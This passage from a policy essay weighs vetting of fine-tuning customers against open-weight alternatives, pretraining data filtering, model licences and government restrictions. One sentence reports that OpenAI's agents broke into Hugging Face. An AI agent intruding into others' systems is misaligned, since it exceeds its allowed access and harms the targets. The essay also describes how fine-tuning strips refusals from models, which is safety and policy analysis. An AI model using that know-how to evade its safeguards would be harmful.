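Under this rule, anyone could fine-tune GPT-4.1 without being vetted. A developer that sold fine-tuning of Mythos 5 would have to vet its customers, because Mythos 5 is well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Mythos Preview is a harder case. Anthropic's ExploitBench result would be a reason to stop worrying about the model's ability to build exploits, but the evaluator would still have to compare it with GLM-5.3 on complete network attacks.

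The billing firm would have to go through vetting to fine-tune Mythos 5, even though its training data is harmless. Researchers have weakened a closed model's refusals by training it on harmless data, so the firm could end up with a model more willing to build exploits. The firm should still pass quickly, since it can prove it is a real company with a real product. The university group would have a harder time because it wants to make refusals fail. If the developer turned the group down, the rule would at least let it run its experiment later, when an open-weight model had caught up.

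That delay would make the rule much less useful to the firm. By the time an open-weight model has caught up in dangerous skills, one has probably caught up in most useful skills too, since the general lag is about four to six months, no longer than the cyber lag. The firm would then get access to a closed model just as it stopped needing one. The university group would gain more, because studying an open-weight model can never answer its question about the closed one. Firms would benefit mostly from the rule's other half, which ties a refusal to a specific danger and so gives them something to challenge.

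The measurements the rule needs are disputed. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it had caught up with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but not on the simulated network, so the developer could have dropped the vetting or kept it, depending on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind in overall capability. Commercial interests make these disputes worse. Z.ai gains from showing that its model has caught up. A closed developer gains from a large gap if it wants to justify vetting, or from a small one if it wants governments to restrict open weights. A public body such as AISI would be a better judge than either company, if the developers gave it access to their models.

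An evaluator also has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues chose one with a budget in the millions, and a lone criminal could do far less with the same weights. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. An open-weight model might match a closed one for a government agency that can run it privately but be unusable for someone with a laptop, so the rule would need to specify whose access counts.

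The rule also has an especially bad form of the rising-baseline problem, because every closed developer would have to relax its vetting as soon as the least careful open-weight developer released a comparable model, even if the capability concerned was help with biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A closed developer could do this by setting a fixed level of danger above which it never relaxes vetting. It would then turn away some legitimate customers while preventing little immediate harm, but its decisions wouldn't give the next developer another excuse to lower its standards.

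Even a perfect rule would cover only refusals meant to prevent misuse. It wouldn't have kept OpenAI's fine-tuning service open, since OpenAI gave other reasons for closing it. A developer that follows the rule could still turn down the billing firm to save computing power, avoid legal responsibility for what the firm builds, or protect its own products from competition.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

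Developers can influence the skills of open-weight models by choosing what the models learn from. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. If the developer removes the dangerous material beforehand, an attacker who trains away the model's refusals will get little dangerous information from it. Removing virology texts, for example, would make no noticeable difference to the billing firm.

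For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that biology and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. The models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but that it also removed many harmless documents, which could matter to a legitimate biologist.

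OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining text for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general tests and hadn't had its biology data reduced. The two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had no substantial effect, possibly because half of a very large dataset is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results of filtering may depend on exactly how developers do it, but developers often don't publish how much they removed, so their methods are hard to compare.

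Filtering can't hide information that the attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in search results. This matters because web browsing was one of the main reasons the biology version of gpt-oss improved. Filtering therefore helps less against experts who already have the documents than against attackers who wouldn't know what to look for.

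Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would be a poor tool for hackers, but also for the security companies that fix such flaws, and probably for ordinary programmers. So filtering is least promising for hacking, where open-weight models are improving fastest.

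Where filtering does work, it makes vetting for closed models more useful, because a filtered open-weight model is a worse substitute for the attacker but still works just as well for the billing firm. A closed developer could also train a filtered model and let customers tune it with much lighter checks, although it would have to pay for a second pretraining run.

However, attackers will choose whichever model has the most knowledge, so one strong unfiltered release would undo much of the benefit of other developers' filtering. Unfiltered models that people have already downloaded will also remain in use. Filtering can therefore separate legitimate users from attackers only for knowledge that no earlier open-weight model has, and only if all the leading open-weight developers adopt it.

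## Whether strong open-weight models will stay freely available

The billing firm has a good substitute because a few companies, mostly Chinese, give away their best models. Attackers benefit from the same releases. None of these companies has to continue, and during 2026 several began to delay their releases, attach conditions to them, or withhold the weights of their strongest models.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

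Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and immediately sold access through its own service, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, Axios reported, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but seems to have been more surprised by its skill at exploiting them. According to the German site KIberblick, Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

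Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. The weights came out in late August, on the 28th according to KIberblick and on the 25th according to the Italian technology site Noze.

The delay made the billing firm wait two weeks, which is short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. It was also temporary, whereas the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models has no end date. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model once its weights are public, so an attacker can train away any refusals Z.ai added in August. The lasting benefit of the delay is probably that organisations fixed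 flaws before the release.

### Whom the GLM-5.3 licence binds

GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The GLM-5.3 licence copies that text almost word for word and explicitly permits fine-tuning, but it adds one condition. Noze explains that a company needs to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if both of these are true:

- It sells other people access to run or fine-tune the model, in a way that gives them meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
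- It and its affiliates together had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The licence exempts products that build the model into specific features and services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

The billing firm is exempt because its revenue is tiny, and it would be exempt anyway because it sells billing software rather than access to a model. The clause could still affect it through its supplier. A hospital might insist that the firm keep patients' notes with one of the largest cloud companies. That company would have to submit to a review by a Chinese developer before it could sell fine-tuning of GLM-5.3, and it might well refuse. The firm could probably still rent machines from the same company and run the model itself, since the company would then be selling computing rather than access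 to a model. But the firm would then take on the work and expense that hosted fine-tuning avoids. A small host could also fall under the clause as soon as a large company bought it, because affiliates' revenue counts.

The clause's review of the largest cloud companies does little for safety, because an attacker can use a smaller host or run the weights privately. The condition may be partly commercial, since those companies are best placed to undercut Z.ai's own service. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model that Anthropic's researchers used to build a cheap exploit. Z.ai released Flash under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

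### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy could stop a release altogether. In December 2026 the company published a summary of how it manages systemic risks, by which it means severe, wide-reaching harm from abilities that have both good and bad uses. *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes three levels, each based on how a new model compares with existing ones.

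| Level | Capability of the new model | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | No special conditions |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A check against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test with the safeguards removed; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
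| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show an adequate margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and records this internally |

The test without safeguards is a real improvement on the usual practice of testing only the released version.

L1 depends only on a model's marginal risk, which falls as the baseline rises. If Moonshot publishes something more dangerous, DeepSeek's next model can move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. A model in L1 can also still do harm. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

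DeepSeek would withhold weights at L3, but it has a lot of discretion because it judges its own safety margin, and IT之家 reports no requirement for an outside check. DeepSeek has also had little occasion to apply L3, since its models have been months behind the best closed ones. The policy will be tested when the company has a model that could lead the world and has to decide whether to release its weights.

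### Missing weights and missing skills

Other developers have already withheld weights or limited what their models can do. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model in the autumn but did not publish the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which customers can still fine-tune on Tinker.

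Ding and Anderson present all three as part of a retreat from offensive cyber capability, but Alibaba may have had commercial reasons. Earlier in the year, the software developer Alderson noted in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba was increasingly releasing models first, or only, through its own service. Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights popular, did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Such a condition might have been awkward for Cursor, which initially didn't mention that it had built Composer on a Kimi model.

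An open-weight model that lacks a skill affects refused customers very differently from a model whose weights are not released. The next table extends the earlier invented example. Suppose the next closed model is worth 120 to the billing firm when tuned and 90 when prompted, and lets an attacker do 16 units of damage when tuned and 3 when prompted. An open-weight model that kept pace would be worth 95 to the firm and allow 14 units of damage. The older open-weight model, which everyone can still download, is worth 75 and allows 8. As before, vetting stops 80% of attackers.

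| What open-weight developers do with their next model | Firm's best substitute | Harm of refusal | Attacker's best substitute | Benefit of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it in full | 95 | 25 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Publish it without the dangerous skill | 95 | 25 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Keep the weights | 90 | 30 | 8 | 6.4 |

If open-weight developers hold back the same dangerous capabilities that lead closed developers to vet fine-tuning customers, vetting becomes useful again, because an attacker who fails it has no equally good alternative. The billing firm loses nothing if open-weight developers remove only those capabilities, but it has to rely on prompting if they withhold the weights entirely.

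A security company is worse off in both cases, because the missing skill is the one it wants. It would then depend on the closed developers' vetting, so it would have a much stronger claim than it does today to published conditions and a quick decision.

Removing the skill is also less certain to work than withholding the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that stripping material on cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates the risk. An attacker with data and money may be able to train some of the skill back in, which is impossible if the weights never leave the developer. Either measure works only until another developer releases the weights of a comparably strong model with the skill intact.

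### What Washington can restrict

The US government has mostly left open weights alone. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary review of new AI models, and in July a senior official hinted at further action on open models from China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). The framework for the review, which the White House doesn't plan to publish, says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists stronger measures that the administration has considered:

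- an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches
- placing Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence
- an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, and describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. In November officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* calls this a "name and shame" approach and adds that it wasn't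 clear whether the idea was gaining support. Companies could still use Chinese models under such a rule, but it could hurt the billing firm if it applied to small companies and a hospital read the notice.

Export controls are a poor tool once weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In its opening example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Nobody could switch off GLM-5.3 in this way, because its weights are public. The Biden administration in effect accepted this limit in its export rule of January 2025, which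 covered some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes.

A ban on using published weights would have an even worse defect, because the billing firm would obey it while criminals ignored it. In the table, the firm would return to prompting, with a harm of 30, while the attacker kept the newest open-weight model and the benefit of vetting stayed at 1.6. Making hosts liable would be a little better targeted, because some attackers rent from hosts too, but it could easily end cheap services like Tinker's for everyone.

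The US government has more influence over future models than existing ones. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes this as the latest step to limit China's use of the chips to train its best models. The restriction could slow the next open-weight release without affecting models already released.

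### Building an American supply

Four days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models are already widely used in the American economy and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American model that does. They also recommend tracking which Chinese models are in use and punishing developers who train on American models' output without permission.

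Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures showing that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, measured by tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models, so its customers may be more willing than most to switch models. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". A customer refused fine-tuning would have a similar complaint. Uren finds the report vaguer about the dangers of using Chinese models, and points out that DoorDash already treats the model's output as untrusted and verifies the files it downloads.

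This proposal would help refused customers more than any other American proposal. It would give the billing firm a model that hospitals are unlikely to reject for its origin, and a supply that doesn't depend on Beijing. It would also help attackers as much as any other equally capable open model, unless the developers left out the dangerous skills.

### What Beijing can stop

China's government is in a stronger position, because it can act before publication. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness with security and control. Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a July speech, which some observers took as a firm commitment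 to openness, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was about security and control.

China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Free models spread Chinese technology around the world, bring startups investment and talent, and undercut American companies. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to end open releases, because it already watches domestic networks closely. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change its mind.

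There have been signs of that since he wrote. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson. Under the draft, language models that count as "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. If publishing weights counts as deployment abroad, such a limit would amount to a ban on publishing them, since anyone anywhere can download a public file. The draft isn't law, and its reach depends largely on what "world-leading" means. The term might cover only models like those in DeepSeek's L3, or it might cover every Chinese model that the billing firm would want to tune.

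### The case for and against restriction

In July, an industry letter responding to the American proposals warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have backed it. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models whatever the US government does, so closing down American ones would push them towards Chinese ones.

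Leading closed developers have stressed the danger of open-weight models. Anthropic's Guillaume Princen considers them riskier by definition. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on China's advanced AI, calls the Chinese systems a serious and growing threat to American national security and counts at least seven developers that publish capable ones.

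Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and used to advise the White House, argues that open weights discourage investment in better models because a company can't recover the cost of something its rivals give away. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

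Nearly everyone in this argument has a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips that run open models as well as closed ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free models. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. Brockman's warning fits AISI's finding that open-weight models are catching up at hacking, and the letter's claim that a broad ban would hurt many legitimate users is right.

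Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between them. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't exempt open models from the duties to reduce risk that closed models ought to have. This is probably the best option for refused customers, provided the duties apply before release and concern specific dangers. Developers could then meet them by removing the dangerous skill and still publish the weights.

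### How long existing models would stay good enough

Existing open-weight models would keep working even if every developer stopped releasing new ones. A firm that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it for as long as it has the hardware, and can retrain it when the billing codes change. But closed models would keep improving, so the firm's substitute would gradually get worse by comparison.

On 1 September, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's ECI, and the best score was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, without a stronger open-weight model, the gap would be roughly 12 points after six months and 19 after a year.

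How soon this would matter depends on how much the customer gains from fine-tuning. Makora's training multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by 4.3. By Epoch's formula, that gain is worth about 18 index points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 7 on one with ARC-AGI's. If a firm gained as much by tuning Kimi K3, prompting the best closed model would become the better option after about eleven months in the first case and less than two in the second. For a firm with a much smaller gain, prompting may already be better. These estimates assume that closed models improve as quickly at the firm's task as they do on the index. They may improve more slowly on a simple task where accuracy is already near its limit, so the tuned model's advantage may last longer there.

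If developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models, a firm that can't send its records to anyone would keep using the one it has, and would suffer only if its competitors could use something better. Many academic studies would be barely affected, since the papers that CSET reviewed report useful work with models far behind the best of their time. But researchers who wanted to study the internal workings of the strongest models would have nothing new to examine.

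Developers are more likely to delay releasing weights than to stop entirely. If they published weights only once a model was a year behind the best closed one, open-weight models would permanently trail by about 14 points. The delay would suit the billing firm much better than having no new open-weight models, and it would give defenders a year to prepare for each new capability.

### Open models as a limit on prices

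Customers who never download an open-weight model can still benefit from its existence, because the threat of switching can hold down the prices of closed models. Alderson draws on the economics of contestable markets, in which even a few dominant companies behave competitively if their customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He argues that if closed developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work. He compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which push down the price of older medicines and leave companies to earn their profits on new ones.

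He puts the price of hosted open-weight models at generally less than 10% of the closed models' price per token, although Tunguz found the median one only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. Alderson admits that the theory doesn't fit perfectly, because it assumes that a new competitor can enter the market without sinking much money into it, and training a leading model is very expensive.

His argument holds only if open-weight models remain good enough for customers to switch to. A year-old open-weight model may still keep down the price of sorting emails, but not the price of work that only the newest models can do. If new releases stopped, closed developers could raise prices on difficult work first and on easier work later, as the free models aged. Customers who were refused fine-tuning and prompted a closed model instead would then pay more for that too.

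So far this competition seems to have had much less influence on whether closed developers offer fine-tuning. OpenAI decided to close its public fine-tuning service in May 2026, when customers could already download open-weight models stronger than any model it let the public tune. Cheap alternatives may even have made the decision easier, since some of the customers it would lose could switch to them.

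Alderson concedes that he may be too pessimistic, because faster hardware could make it easier to train a model that is good enough. Developers with less money might then replace those that stop publishing their models. Distilling closed models could help them, but they would still need a strong base model, and most strong open-weight ones today come from the companies that are now reconsidering whether to keep publishing them.
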